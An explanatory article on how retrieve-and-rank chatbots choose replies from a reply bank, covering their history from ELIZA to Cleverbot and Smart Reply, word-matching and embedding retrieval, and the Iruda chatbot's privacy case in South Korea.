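# Chatbots that retrieve and rank replies: how they work, why they are shallow, and how they compare with generative models

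## What a retrieve-and-rank chatbot is and where it came from

A retrieve-and-rank chatbot is a program that holds a conversation by choosing its replies from a large collection of sentences that people wrote, called the reply bank. When a user types a message, the program searches the bank for possible replies, scores the most promising ones by how well they fit the conversation so far, and sends the highest-scoring one unchanged. Most chatbots in use today instead run on a generative model, such as a large language model, which composes its reply word by word.

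Researchers built retrieve-and-rank systems mainly for chitchat, which is conversation on any topic with no task to complete. *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems* (Huang, Zhu and Gao, 2020) contrasts chitchat with task-oriented dialogue such as flight booking. A booking bot succeeds if it gathers the details and books the ticket in as few turns as possible. A chitchat bot has the vaguer goal of keeping the user engaged, which a joke, a film tip or a word of comfort might all serve. It is hard to define what makes a chitchat reply good, but people have posted millions of examples online, so copying them was attractive. In *Chitchat/Open-Domain Dialogue*, a lecture at Charles University in Prague, Dušek (2025) points out that people don't discuss every topic with everyone, because strangers lack the shared background. He also notes that "chatbot" once meant only chitchat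 programs but now covers any dialogue system.

All that the program has to go on is the context: the user's latest message together with the earlier turns of the conversation.

### One message, from bank to reply

Suppose a chatbot has a bank of five replies, each stored beside the message it originally answered. A user mentions lying on the sofa with an ice pack, the bot asks what happened, and the user types, "Went on a hike and my knees are killing me."

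| Stored message | Reply in the bank | Telling words shared with the new message | Ranker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| My knees are killing me after that run | Put some ice on them tonight | 2 (knees, killing) | 0.41 |
| Did a hike on Sunday, never again | Oh no, how far did you get? | 1 (hike) | 0.78 |
| This heat is killing me | Buy a fan, it changed my life | 1 (killing) | 0.05 |
| What time is dinner? | About seven, I think | 0 | none |
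| Do you like jazz? | Only when it's live | 0 | none |

The first stage is the retriever, a fast, crude search that cuts the whole bank down to a short list. Here it counts the less common words that the new message shares with each stored message, and keeps the three with the most. The replies to those three messages are the candidates. The second stage is the ranker, a slower model trained on real conversations, which scores the candidates one by one on how well they fit the context.

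The scores in the table are invented, but they show what the second stage is for. Word counting put the ice reply first. A ranker that also uses the earlier turns can lower that reply's score, since the user already has an ice pack, and can nearly rule out the fan reply, which was retrieved because of the word "killing". So the bot sends "Oh no, how far did you get?", exactly as a stranger once typed it to someone else, and can't add anything about the knees. The first weakness Dušek lists for this design is that a retrieval system can't produce a sentence that isn't in its bank.

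### Why there are two stages

With five replies, the ranker could score them all. Real banks hold hundreds of thousands or millions of replies, and the accurate scorers are too slow to score every one.

In *Poly-encoders* (2019), Humeau, Shuster and colleagues at Facebook AI Research timed two ways of scoring candidate replies. A cross-encoder reads the context and one candidate together and outputs a single score. On one graphics processor, it took 2.6 seconds to score 1,000 candidates. For 100,000, a more realistic number, the researchers extrapolated to 266 seconds, or nearly four and a half minutes to choose one reply. A bi-encoder turns the context and the candidate separately into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that related texts get similar lists. It then scores the pair with a dot product, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It took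 19 milliseconds for 1,000 candidates and 22 for 100,000.

The bi-encoder is fast because it does most of its work in advance. A reply's embedding does not depend on the context, so the system can compute and store embeddings for the entire bank once. When a message arrives, the model embeds only that new text, and the rest is arithmetic that graphics processors do very fast. The cross-encoder can't do any of this work in advance because it processes the context and the candidate together, so each new message requires a full run of the model for every reply. Newer chips shorten all these times, but the cross-encoder's computation still grows with each reply in the bank.

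The bi-encoder is faster, but the cross-encoder picked out the original human reply more often in every dialogue test that Humeau and colleagues ran. This is why the work is split between a fast retriever that makes a short list and a cross-encoder that ranks it. At the speed Humeau's team measured, a cross-encoder needs about a quarter of a second to rank 100 replies. However, the ranker can't choose a reply that the retriever has dropped. If the best reply in the toy bank had been stored with the message "My legs are wrecked from all that climbing", word counting would have dropped it before the ranker ran.

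### From hand-written rules to learned rankers

The earliest chatbots had no bank of conversations. ELIZA, which Weizenbaum (1966) wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered by rearranging the user's own words. It scanned the sentence for keywords, each of which could carry a rank, and then tried the templates attached to the keyword it had chosen. For "It seems that you hate me", one template looks for "you", then any words, then "me". The matching rule keeps only the words in the middle and puts them into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If the program found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or went back to something earlier in the conversation. Weizenbaum gave it the part of a psychotherapist because a therapist who hears about a boat ride and answers "Tell me about boats" seems to have a purpose, while anyone else would seem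 ignorant.

ELIZA was less convincing outside the role of a therapist. *Filter, Rank, and Transfer the Knowledge* (Jafarpour and Burges, 2010) includes a short chat in which a user asks permission to ask a question and ELIZA replies "I see." The user then asks when ELIZA was born, and it replies "We were discussing you, not me." Later programs such as A.L.I.C.E. had far more rules but were just as brittle, because a person had to foresee each kind of remark and write a rule for it.

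Rollo Carpenter avoided this by letting users supply the lines. His program Jabberwacky went online in the second half of the 1990s, and its website carried the line "It stores everything everyone has ever said". Rettberg (2004) quoted that line in *Jabberwacky* and reported that the bot had come third in the 2003 Loebner Prize, a contest modelled on the Turing test. The winner, Jabberwock, used a file its makers had written, with stock phrases to cover the gaps, and Rettberg found it the more human-like of the two. According to The Register's *Do Artificial Intelligence Chatbots look like their programmers?* (2006), Carpenter said Jabberwacky had by then stored 11 million lines. He denied that it had any pre-written tricks and described it as an imitator of other people's intelligence that did not think.

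Jabberwacky became Cleverbot, and *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), from Carpenter's company Existor, explains how it works. The program starts with an empty database. If a user types "hello", the program stores the line and, having nothing else to send, sends "hello" back. If the user then types "how are you?", the database holds one possible reply to "hello". After twenty years of such exchanges, Cleverbot was choosing from 279 million stored interactions by 2016. It compared whole lines by their similarity as strings of characters and matched the entire current conversation against past ones. In Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*, Carpenter described the task as picking the most suitable response for the current conversation from perhaps tens of thousands of past responses to "how are you?".

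That article followed a 2011 contest in which 59 percent of the people who chatted with Cleverbot took it for a human. But the contest version ran 42 database searches per reply, while the public website ran three, and Existor also mentions another test with a result of 42 percent.

Cleverbot relied on text similarity. The next idea was to learn from data which reply suits which message. In 2010, *Filter, Rank, and Transfer the Knowledge*, a short paper by Jafarpour, Burges and Ritter with the same title as the longer report, described a pipeline much like the toy one above. A filter cut two million Twitter replies to about two thousand. A ranker built from many small decision trees then used 300 hand-designed features of the message and the reply to pick the best hundred. A third model, trained on the Twitter data and a small set of replies that the researchers' colleagues had judged in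 a web game, chose the final reply. To "I like Oranges" the system answered "unless you eat like 10 acre of them at one time ... no". Asked about the weather in Seattle, it answered "perfect for a day off ...", which would suit most cities on most days. The researchers saw selection as a first step and left altering the chosen reply to suit the user for later work.

In 2013 and 2014 a group at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab recast the problem as search, with the user's message as the query and posts and comments from the Chinese service Weibo as the text to search. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation* (Ji, Lu and Li, 2014) also distinguished retrieval-based from generation-based conversation. It favored retrieval on the grounds that a generated reply may not be proper language at all, which was a serious objection at the time.

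Neural networks took over the scoring from 2015. The early examples Humeau and colleagues cite include two from that year, one using recurrent networks and the other convolutional networks, and both embedded the context and the reply separately. By 2019 the leading rankers were transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which had trained on large amounts of general text before training on dialogue.

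In the same years, neural networks began to write replies, at first badly. Dušek dates them from 2015 and lists their faults: short, dull answers that would fit any context, and inconsistent ones, such as different answers to "How old are you?" and "What's your age?" Even Cleverbot's makers were trying the method by the start of 2016. They trained a small network on 7.5 million rows of their own logs, and it replied "no i'm not" when a user told it that it was a neural network. Around 2020, much larger generative models, among them Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot, began to outperform retrieval, and from 2022 large language models took over the field. Retrieval still has a smaller role, and Dušek still recommends the older mixed designs, which use it for jokes and trivia.

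### Writing a reply, and retrieving something to write from

A generative model has no bank. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "what is your", in Existor's example, that might be "name", "age" or "favourite". The program picks a word, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. (Current models work with pieces of words, but the loop is the same.) Huang and colleagues fit both designs into one formula:

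Ŷ = argmax over Y in Ω of P(Y | X, C)

X is the latest message, C the earlier turns, P the model's score for a reply Y, and Ω the set of replies the system may choose from. For a retrieval system, Ω is the short list. For a generative model, Ω contains every string its vocabulary allows, so a vocabulary of V words gives V^m possible replies of m words. Existor's small network had a vocabulary of about 200,000 words, which allows eight quadrillion three-word replies, compared with the 279 million interactions in Cleverbot's active database. Nearly all of the possible replies are gibberish. No program could score each one, so the generative model builds a single reply from left to right.

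Today's chatbots often retrieve documents too, but a generative model then writes the answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) named this method retrieval-augmented generation. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual steps. The system embeds a collection of documents in advance, embeds the user's question when it arrives, fetches the closest few documents, and passes them to the model with the question. The search is much like a bi-encoder's, and both use the dot product. A retrieve-and-rank chatbot sends the text it finds to the user, so that text has to work as a line of conversation. In retrieval-augmented generation the text goes to the model and the user may never see it, so a dry paragraph on knee pain from a medical handbook is fine. If a retrieve-and-rank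 chatbot chooses a bad reply, the user sees it unchanged, while a generative model may ignore a good document or, as Dušek also notes, copy it verbatim. A few systems fall between the two. DocChat, which Yan, Duan and colleagues built in 2016, searched ordinary documents instead of stored conversations, but it copied its replies from them without generating any text.

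## The reply bank: where replies come from and what they cover

Most reply banks start as a crawl of conversations between people, usually public ones. The crawl yields pairs of a message and a reply someone gave to it, although a bank can also hold sentences with no message attached, as part of Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce did. Some of the raw replies are empty, some answer a third person, some are advertisements, and many make sense only to two people who know each other. Most of the work of building a bank is removing these, and every rule for doing so also removes some good replies.

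### Cleaning the Weibo comments

Ji and colleagues wanted their bank of Weibo posts and comments to cover fairly focused topics, so they didn't sample the site at random. They started with ten hand-picked researchers in natural language processing, each with at least 100 followers and an average of two or more posts a day. From the accounts that these ten followed, they reached 3,200 users, mainly professors, researchers and students. They collected those users' posts from 5 April to 5 June 2013, along with the comments, which could come from anyone. The most common topics were research, the arts and sciences, the technology industry, and daily life such as travel and food.

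The first filter dropped any pair whose post had fewer than ten Chinese characters or whose comment had fewer than five. The team's example is the comment "Wow" on a post recommending a restaurant despite the long waiting line. A text that short gives a matching program almost no information, and it fits so many posts that it adds little to any of them. The rule matters because the team's own standard for a suitable reply favored short, general comments such as "Well said!", most of which the filter had already removed. Character counts are crude, though. One of the team's examples of a good answer, to someone asking where a conference will take place, is "New York, as I heard", which is exactly five characters long in Chinese, so the filter would keep it but drop a plain "New York".

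Two more filters targeted comments that answered other commenters instead of the post. Ji's team noticed that after the first 100 comments on a popular post, a fair share addressed earlier comments, so they kept only the first 100 for each post. They also removed any comment that explicitly addressed another comment. Without these filters, the bank would have stored such comments as replies to the post, and a retriever that found the post would have offered them as candidates.

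As a last filter, the team deleted any long comment that appeared more than twice under different posts, treating it as a likely advertisement. They then stripped out punctuation and emoticons and split the text into words, since written Chinese has no spaces. They ended up with 38,016 posts and 618,104 comments, about 16 comments per post.

None of these filters checks whether a reply depends on missing background. In one example from the same work, a user posts about watching the sunset with a big glass of wine on their first day in Hawaii, and a comment asks when their talk will be. The commenter knew the trip was for a conference, but the reply would confuse someone on holiday who got it from a chatbot. Ji and colleagues argued that the collection is still a rich resource because it has so many self-contained pairs. That may be true, but the pairs that need background stay in the bank,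 and the ranker has to avoid them.

A frequency threshold, which keeps only sentences that many people have written, would remove most replies that depend on private background, because they rarely recur word for word. The builder would not have to identify them. Google used a threshold like this to build the replies for its email feature Smart Reply. It would also remove most of what makes the Weibo comments entertaining.

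### Giving the bank one voice

Another commenter under the Hawaii post is also watching the sunset with a glass of wine and asks which hotel the user is staying at. Someone else complains of being stuck at the airport, eating fries at McDonald's, because the flight to Honolulu is late. Ji's team counted the airport comment as self-contained because anyone can understand it, but it would be false coming from a chatbot. A bank drawn from thousands of people contains replies about thousands of different lives, and the program outputs whichever reply scores best on a given turn, regardless of whose life it describes.

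In customer service this is easier to handle, because the agents already write in their employer's style. *Deploying a Retrieval based Response Model for Task Oriented Dialogues* (2022) describes a bot that keeps the desired style by using human agents' replies from real dialogues. The task was harder for Google's Smart Reply, which drew on ordinary people's email. In *Smart Reply*, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) give examples of common replies that they didn't want to suggest. "Your the best!" contains a mistake, "thanks hon!" would be jarring between most correspondents, and "yup, got it thx" was too informal to match the rest of the product. "Leave me alone" is correct English but a terrible suggestion. They point out that restricting the vocabulary can deal with swearing and misspellings but can't catch every way a sentence may offend. So they built a set of approved replies and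 let the model choose only from those.

The obvious way to give a chitchat bot a character is to take its replies only from people who resemble that character. Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, did this for its chatbot Iruda with messages by women in their twenties. This gives the bot a consistent way of talking but not a consistent biography, because women in their twenties have different jobs, families and home towns, and the bot may use a different woman's message at each turn.

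### Common messages and rare ones

Some messages recur far more often than others. Cleverbot had many past responses to "how are you?", so the difficulty was choosing among them. Ji's team tried a much rarer message, an announcement that Professor Wang will teach a course on natural language processing next semester. The system found a reply whose writer was jealous and hoped to attend Professor Li's course some day. The reply needed only a different name, but a retrieval system can't change the replies it finds. Names, dates and places are often the reason for writing a message, and they also make it rare. If the reply must also fit the earlier turns, the number of possible contexts multiplies with each turn.

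Google's work on Smart Reply gives a sense of how many replies are rare. The feature, in the email app Inbox, suggested three short replies for the user to tap. Although a person made the final choice, its designers, like those of a retrieval chatbot, had to cover an open-ended stream of messages with a fixed list. In a random sample of ten million replies of at most about ten words, Kannan and colleagues found that more than 40 percent occurred only once.

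Under the Good–Turing estimate, a rule in statistics, the chance that the next item is missing from a sample is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that appear once. So a bank that stored all ten million replies would still lack the exact wording of about two in five of the next short replies people typed. It would lack a larger share of longer replies, since there are more ways to write them.

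Exact wording is too strict a test, though, because "Sure, I'll be there" and "I will be there" do the same job. To exploit this, Kannan's team grouped replies by intent:

1. They took the most frequent sentences from anonymized email, a few million in all.
2. A parser reduced each sentence to its core, so that "Thanks for your kind update" and "Thanks for the status update" counted as one.
3. They defined 100 groups by hand, such as thanks, with three to five example sentences each. An algorithm spread these labels to other sentences that shared words and phrases with the examples.
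4. The algorithm then picked 100 sentences that still had no label, treated them as possible new groups and ran again, until no new groups appeared. This found up to five times as many groups as the team had started with.
5. Human raters checked the sentences that fitted each group best.

On a typical day the system produced about 12,900 different suggestions, which belonged to only 376 groups, each representing an intent. Users tapped 4,115 of those suggestions, from 313 groups. The team concluded that a list of five or ten stock replies would have been far too small. The system also used the groups to avoid offering three versions of the same reply. When the team turned off the rules for variety and showed the three top-scoring replies, clicks fell by about 7.5 percent.

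The most common replies fit many emails. Kannan and colleagues ran a test limited to emails whose actual reply was in the approved set. When they ranked the set by frequency alone, ignoring the email, the actual reply was among the top ten 32 percent of the time. Their neural network, which used the email, raised this to 48 percent.

Unlike a chatbot, which has to answer whatever the user types, Smart Reply could also suggest nothing. A separate classifier estimated whether the user would answer an email from a phone at all, and it held back suggestions for newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. Only about 11 percent of messages got suggestions. Users accepted a suggestion for 10 percent of the replies they sent from phones in Inbox. That was a success for the product, but it came from the emails that were easiest to cover.

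When the bank has nothing specific, a generic reply can fill the gap, and builders can decide how readily that happens. Kannan's model leaned toward common but unspecific answers, so the team penalized replies that would suit a broad range of messages, and "Yes!" dropped out of the top ten for an invitation to a meeting. The following year, Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, replaced the model with a faster one and ran into the opposite problem. Their training method presented common replies as wrong answers more often than rare ones, which pushed the model toward long, specific sentences. Asked "Did you manage to print the document?", it suggested "It's printed." and "I have printed it." People are more likely to tap "Yes, I did." or "No, I didn't." So Henderson's team changed the score:

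S_f(x, y) = S_m(x, y) + α log P_LM(y)

S_m is the model's score for reply y to email x, and P_LM(y) is the probability that a language model gives the reply without the email as input, which is high for common phrases. The weight α sets how much commonness counts, and the team tuned it in live experiments. Kannan and colleagues had lowered the scores of generic replies, while Henderson's team raised them. Both teams wanted replies that users would accept, and one-tap email replies can be blander than conversation.

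### Why a larger bank helps less and less

If two in five replies are unique, one option is to collect more of them. The best figures on this come from customer service. *Building a Production Model for Retrieval-Based Chatbots* (Swanson, Yu and colleagues, 2019) used about 595,000 help-desk conversations to build banks of 1,000 and 10,000 replies in two ways. The first took the most frequent agent messages, which produced many near-duplicates. To avoid these, the second grouped all the messages by meaning into 1,000 or 10,000 clusters and took the most common message from each.

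They defined coverage as the share of cases in which the bank contains the message the agent sent, ignoring small differences such as punctuation. They also gave three people 322 conversations, each with replies from all four banks and the agent's own reply, without saying where each reply came from. A reply counted as acceptable if it was "good", meaning relevant but vague ("I'm sorry to hear that"), or "great", meaning it dealt with the issue.

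| Source of the reply | Coverage | Great | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most frequent | 33.4% | 54% | 80% |
| 10,000 most frequent | 45.0% | 56% | 80% |
| 1,000 from clusters | 23.3% | 55% | 77% |
| 10,000 from clusters | 38.4% | 57% | 80% |
| Human agent | | 60% | 84% |

The thousand most frequent replies cover a third of all cases, and the next nine thousand add less than 12 percentage points. On average, a reply in the first group covers about 26 times as many cases as one in the second. The gains shrink because the most frequent replies are added first.

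A larger bank also makes ranking harder. When the agent's message was in the bank, the model put it first 27.3 percent of the time with 1,000 frequent replies and 13.6 percent of the time with 10,000. Multiplied by coverage, these rates mean the bot would have sent exactly what the agent sent in 9.1 percent of all cases with the small bank and 6.1 percent with the large one. Part of the loss is harmless, since the model may have picked a near-duplicate of the agent's sentence, and the human ratings hardly changed. With 322 conversations, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance. Swanson's team chose the bank of 1,000 frequent replies, which is the simplest to make and the quickest to check.

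These results come from a narrow domain where agents often repeat themselves. *Deploying a Retrieval based Response Model for Task Oriented Dialogues* also reports that 500 to 1,000 sentences cover a single domain well. Its method picks the most frequent sentence first, then repeatedly adds the most frequent remaining sentence that contributes new information. If agents wrote "Let me check that" 900 times, "I'll check that for you" 850 times and "Your refund is on its way" 300 times, the method would pick the first and third, because the second adds nothing new. In chitchat, a thousand replies can handle greetings, thanks and sympathy, but someone who wants to talk about a particular film needs a reply about that film, and the same is true of every other film. Chitchat therefore benefits from a much bigger bank, though each new reply will be useful less often than the ones before it.

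### Old replies and bad replies

Replies in a bank can also go out of date. "New York, as I heard" answers a question about where a conference will be the year after next, so it was useful for only one year. Another comment in the Weibo work reports that a football match is still 0:0. Matching words or meanings doesn't reveal that such a reply has expired, and a ranker may score it highly because it fits a question about a match so well. A builder can store the date of each reply and drop the old ones, but that shrinks the bank and discards replies like "Enjoy it & don't forget to share your photos!", which is as good now as it was in 2013. The customer-service bot in *Deploying a Retrieval based Response Model for Task Oriented Dialogues* attaches extra instructions to its stored texts, such as a call to an outside system or a condition on the user's profile, so that a live lookup can supply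 the facts that change. This works for a booking or an account balance, but most chitchat has no system to query.

An operator can easily remove a bad reply from the bank by deleting its row and stored embedding, with no training needed. The bot will then never send that string again. A generative model doesn't store its sentences as separate items, so an operator can't rule one out in the same way.

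The hard part is finding the bad replies before the bot uses them. Swanson and colleagues judged that people could not feasibly review more than 10,000 replies. At ten seconds each, one person could read that many in under four working days, but a bank of 100 million, the size of Iruda's, would take about 140 years. Automatic filters help, but many replies are bad only in certain contexts. "Yes, definitely" is harmless after an invitation and appalling after a slur, so no reviewer who sees it alone would remove it. If the operator deletes it after a complaint, the bot can no longer use it to answer invitations, and similar replies such as "Yes, of course" remain in the bank.

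### Iruda

A bank of private conversations can lead to offensive replies and an official investigation, as happened with Iruda, also written Lee Luda. Scatter Lab presented the chatbot as a 20-year-old college student and ran it on Facebook Messenger, where it drew more than 750,000 users in less than a month. In early January 2021 people complained that it was using vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist language. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on 12 January, and the service ended that month (Daum, *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection*, 2021).

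The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarizes the commission's findings. Scatter Lab ran two other apps, Text At and Science of Love, which had collected their users' messages from KakaoTalk, South Korea's popular messaging service. It trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion of these messages, from some 600,000 people, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. It also put about 100 million of the messages, written by women in their twenties, into the reply bank, from which Iruda chose its replies.

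Some of the harm came from sending messages verbatim. Whatever a woman had typed to a friend or partner could reach any of 750,000 strangers, with any personal details still in it. Masking the names would have helped only partly, because the person who first received an unusual sentence might still recognize it. Google's design for Smart Reply avoided this by replacing personal names and phone numbers with placeholders and keeping only sentences that many users had written, which excluded remarks that one person had made once.

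The cause of the offensive language is harder to identify. Because the bot chose from stored messages, a person had typed any slur it sent. Other answers could have been ordinary sentences that became offensive when the ranker chose them as replies to hateful questions. A generative model trained on the same chats might well have picked up the same language, so retrieval explains how the words reached users more than why they were there.

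Scatter Lab's use of the messages without consent would have been unlawful even if Iruda had never repeated one. The company relied on a clause about "New Service Development" in the terms of its two apps. The commission found that logging in under those terms was not explicit consent, because users could not have foreseen from that phrase that their private chats would go into a chatbot. It applied this finding to the training data as well as the reply bank, so a generative bot built from the same messages would have broken the same rule.

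On 28 April 2021 the commission imposed 103.3 million won (about 92,900 US dollars) in penalties for eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. It had never before penalized an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. According to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, the total consisted of a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million. The violations Jo lists include collecting data on children under 14 without a guardian's consent, handling information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and keeping the data of people who had left the apps. None of them concerns the bot's offensive remarks. The commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said even the experts it consulted had disagreed about the case.

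In a violation unrelated to how Iruda chose its replies, Scatter Lab shared AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on the code-sharing site GitHub from October 2019 to January 2021. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 locations, and showed whether people were friends or lovers.

Users also went to court. About 300 people were joining a group suit in January 2021, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs in a class action against the company. According to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear and meaningful consent for the 9.4 billion lines of conversation. The court rejected the company's defenses that it had pseudonymized the data well enough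 and that the training was scientific research, which would not have needed consent. The maker of a generative model could raise the same defenses.

The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). The regulator's fine of 103.3 million won was about 172 won for each of the 600,000 people whose messages Scatter Lab used. If all of them won the lowest award, the company would owe 60 billion won. Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July 2025.

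## Finding candidates in the bank

The ranker orders the candidates, so the retriever only has to get one good reply onto the short list before the user notices a delay.

### Matching words

Counting shared words, as the toy retriever did, left the hike message and the heat message tied with one word each, although "hike" is a much better clue to the topic than "killing". TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) breaks such ties by giving rare words more weight:

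w(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times the word t occurs in the text d, N is the number of texts in the bank, and df(t) is the number of texts that contain t. A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero.

Suppose the bank has grown to a million messages, of which 1,000 contain "hike", 1,000 contain "knees", 10,000 contain "killing" and 100,000 contain "went". With logarithms to base 10, the weights are 3, 3, 2 and 1. If the program ignores very common words such as "my" and "on", the message "Went on a hike and my knees are killing me" becomes a list with these four weights and a zero for every other word in the vocabulary. The program then compares this list q with the list p for a stored message by their cosine similarity:

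cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Without this division, long messages would score well just by containing many words. For "My knees are killing me after that run", the two shared words give a dot product of 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13. Dividing by √23 × √17 gives a score of 0.66.

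| Stored message | Weights | Cosine | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| My knees are killing me after that run | knees 3, killing 2, run 2 | 0.66 | 5.57 |
| Did a hike on Sunday, never again | hike 3, Sunday 2, never 1, again 1 | 0.48 | 3.00 |
| This heat is killing me | heat 2, killing 2 | 0.29 | 2.51 |

The hike message now scores higher than the heat message. The search is fast because the program keeps an index of which messages contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. It scores only the messages listed under the user's four words, at most 112,000 out of a million.

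TF-IDF can put too much weight on a repeated word. Ji and colleagues describe a Weibo post that recommends one code-management tool over another because a rookie on the team would struggle with the second. The post mentions rookies twice, and the two highest-ranked replies were about being a rookie. A reply about version control tools came ninth. The researchers added a small classifier that estimates which words carry the topic of a text, and it moved the version-control reply to first place.

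The last column of the table uses BM25, which Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in the 1990s and which is still the usual baseline for word matching. It limits the effect of repetition within a stored text:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d)(k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁(1 − b + b|d| / avg))

The sum runs over the words t in the user's message. IDF(t) is the rarity weight, f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in the stored text, |d| is that text's length, and avg is the average length in the bank. With the common settings k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, one occurrence in a text of average length multiplies the rarity weight by 1, two occurrences by 1.38 and three by 1.57. The factor never exceeds 2.2, however often the word repeats. In a text twice the average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 0.71. The table uses the same rarity weights as before and an average length of four counted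 words. Words seldom repeat in short chitchat messages, so BM25 and TF-IDF often produce the same order, as they do here.

### Two routes to a reply

So far the program has compared the user's message with stored messages and taken the replies stored with the best matches. This fails when a reply responds to something in the stored message that the new user never mentioned. If the person with sore knees after a run had received the reply "What was your finishing time?", the bot might ask a hiker the same question.

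The other route compares the user's message directly with the replies. It finds nothing in the toy bank, because neither "Put some ice on them tonight" nor "Oh no, how far did you get?" contains "went", "hike", "knees" or "killing". In a bigger bank, it might find "My knees were the same after my first hike", which is a good reply. It might also find "Are your knees killing you?", which contains just as many of those words, but the user has already answered that question.

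Direct matching works best with rare names. Ji's team points out that if a message and a reply both contain "National Palace Museum in Taipei", they are very likely about similar things, and the program needs no training to detect the match.

Ji's team tested the two routes using 422 Weibo posts as new messages. For each post, three simple matchers (one for each route and a third that learned its own weights) each proposed ten comments from the bank. People labeled these comments, about 30 per post, as suitable or unsuitable. A ranker that used only the similarity between the test post and the comments put a suitable comment first for 48.9 percent of the test posts. Adding the similarity between the test post and the comments' original posts raised this to 56.7 percent.

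The stored messages clearly help, but the ranker chose among comments that all three matchers had already gathered, so the experiment doesn't measure how many good replies each route would find on its own in the full bank. The team also didn't report a result for the stored-message route alone.

### Why a good reply may share no words with the message

Search engines can rely on word matching because a person who types "knee pain" wants a page about knee pain, and that page probably contains those words. But a conversational reply may sympathize, ask a question or make a joke, and it usually avoids repeating what the other person just said. For example, the ice reply is about knees but refers to them as "them".

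*Query-Response Interactions by Multi-tasks in Semantic Search for Chatbot Candidate Retrieval* (Shi, Zhang and Rong, 2022) found that more than 67 percent of message–reply pairs from the Chinese social site Douban had no words in common. The figure was 65 percent in technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system. A decade earlier, in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, Ritter, Cherry and Dolan had adapted machine translation software to generate replies to Twitter posts. They found this harder than translating between languages, partly because a post allows a wider range of responses and partly because more words in the post or reply have no counterpart in the other.

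People can also use different words for the same thing. One post in the Weibo test describes a boat rowing into the sunset near Sicily and ends with "Good night!" A suitable comment in the bank compares another sunset to a scene in a film, but it uses a different Chinese word for sunset. The retriever found it only because the comment's original post, about Paris, also ended with "Good night!", and it ranked the comment 25th. Ji's team then added a model that had learned from the Weibo pairs which words tend to correspond, and the comment moved to fourth. Across all 422 posts, adding this model to a ranker that already used the three simple matchers raised the share with a suitable top comment from 57.4 to 60.5 percent.

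Another remedy is to add the missing words to the bank in advance. Penha and Hauff (2022), in *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues*, trained a language model to read a reply and predict the message before it. They appended three such predictions to each stored reply, then ran BM25. For the ice reply, the model might predict "my knee is swollen", so BM25 could find the reply from a message about knees. This worked better when the model predicted only the latest message instead of the whole context, which is longer and gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

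### Searching by meaning

A bi-encoder avoids the problem by comparing embeddings instead of words. The third matcher in the Weibo test was the simplest version. It multiplied the word weights of the post and the comment by two learned tables, which turned them into short lists of numbers, and then compared the lists. After training, "Italy" in a post matched "Sicily", "Mediterranean sea" and "travel" in a comment.

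Modern bi-encoders use transformers for this step. In Penha and Hauff's version, the program joins the turns of the context into one text, with markers between them. A transformer produces a list of numbers for each piece of a word in that text, and the program averages these lists into one embedding, typically of 768 numbers. It then takes the dot product of this embedding with each reply's embedding, which the same transformer computed in advance, and keeps the replies with the highest scores.

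With embeddings of only two numbers, the hiker's message might be (0.8, 0.6), the ice reply (0.6, 0.8) and the jazz reply, "Only when it's live", (−0.6, 0.8). The ice reply scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the jazz reply scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Training adjusts the transformer until real pairs of messages and replies score higher than mismatched ones, and nobody assigns a meaning to either number. A complaint about knees can therefore have an embedding close to that of advice about ice, even if the two share no words.

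This direct route doesn't require a stored message for each reply, so the builder can add sentences that weren't written as replies, such as lines from an essay or a forum post.

With a large bank, even the dot products require a lot of computation. A million embeddings of 768 numbers take up about 3 gigabytes at the usual precision, and 100 million, the size of Iruda's bank, take up about 300. Scoring all 100 million would take about 77 billion multiplications per message. Approximate nearest-neighbor indexes avoid most of this work. One kind sorts a million replies into, say, 1,000 groups of similar embeddings and stores the center of each group. When a message arrives, the program compares it with the 1,000 centers and then with the replies in the ten closest groups, which takes about 11,000 dot products instead of a million. The program may miss the best reply if it is in another group,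 and searching more groups lowers that risk but takes longer.

Other indexes use trees that repeatedly split the space in two. Because every split separates some close neighbors, programs build many trees with different splits. Shi's team used 400 trees for 100,000 Douban replies and compared their search time with that of Lucene, a standard word-search program. The trees took about half as long as Lucene to fetch ten candidates, about as long to fetch 50, and twice as long to fetch 190. Speed is little reason to prefer either method for the short lists that chatbots use.

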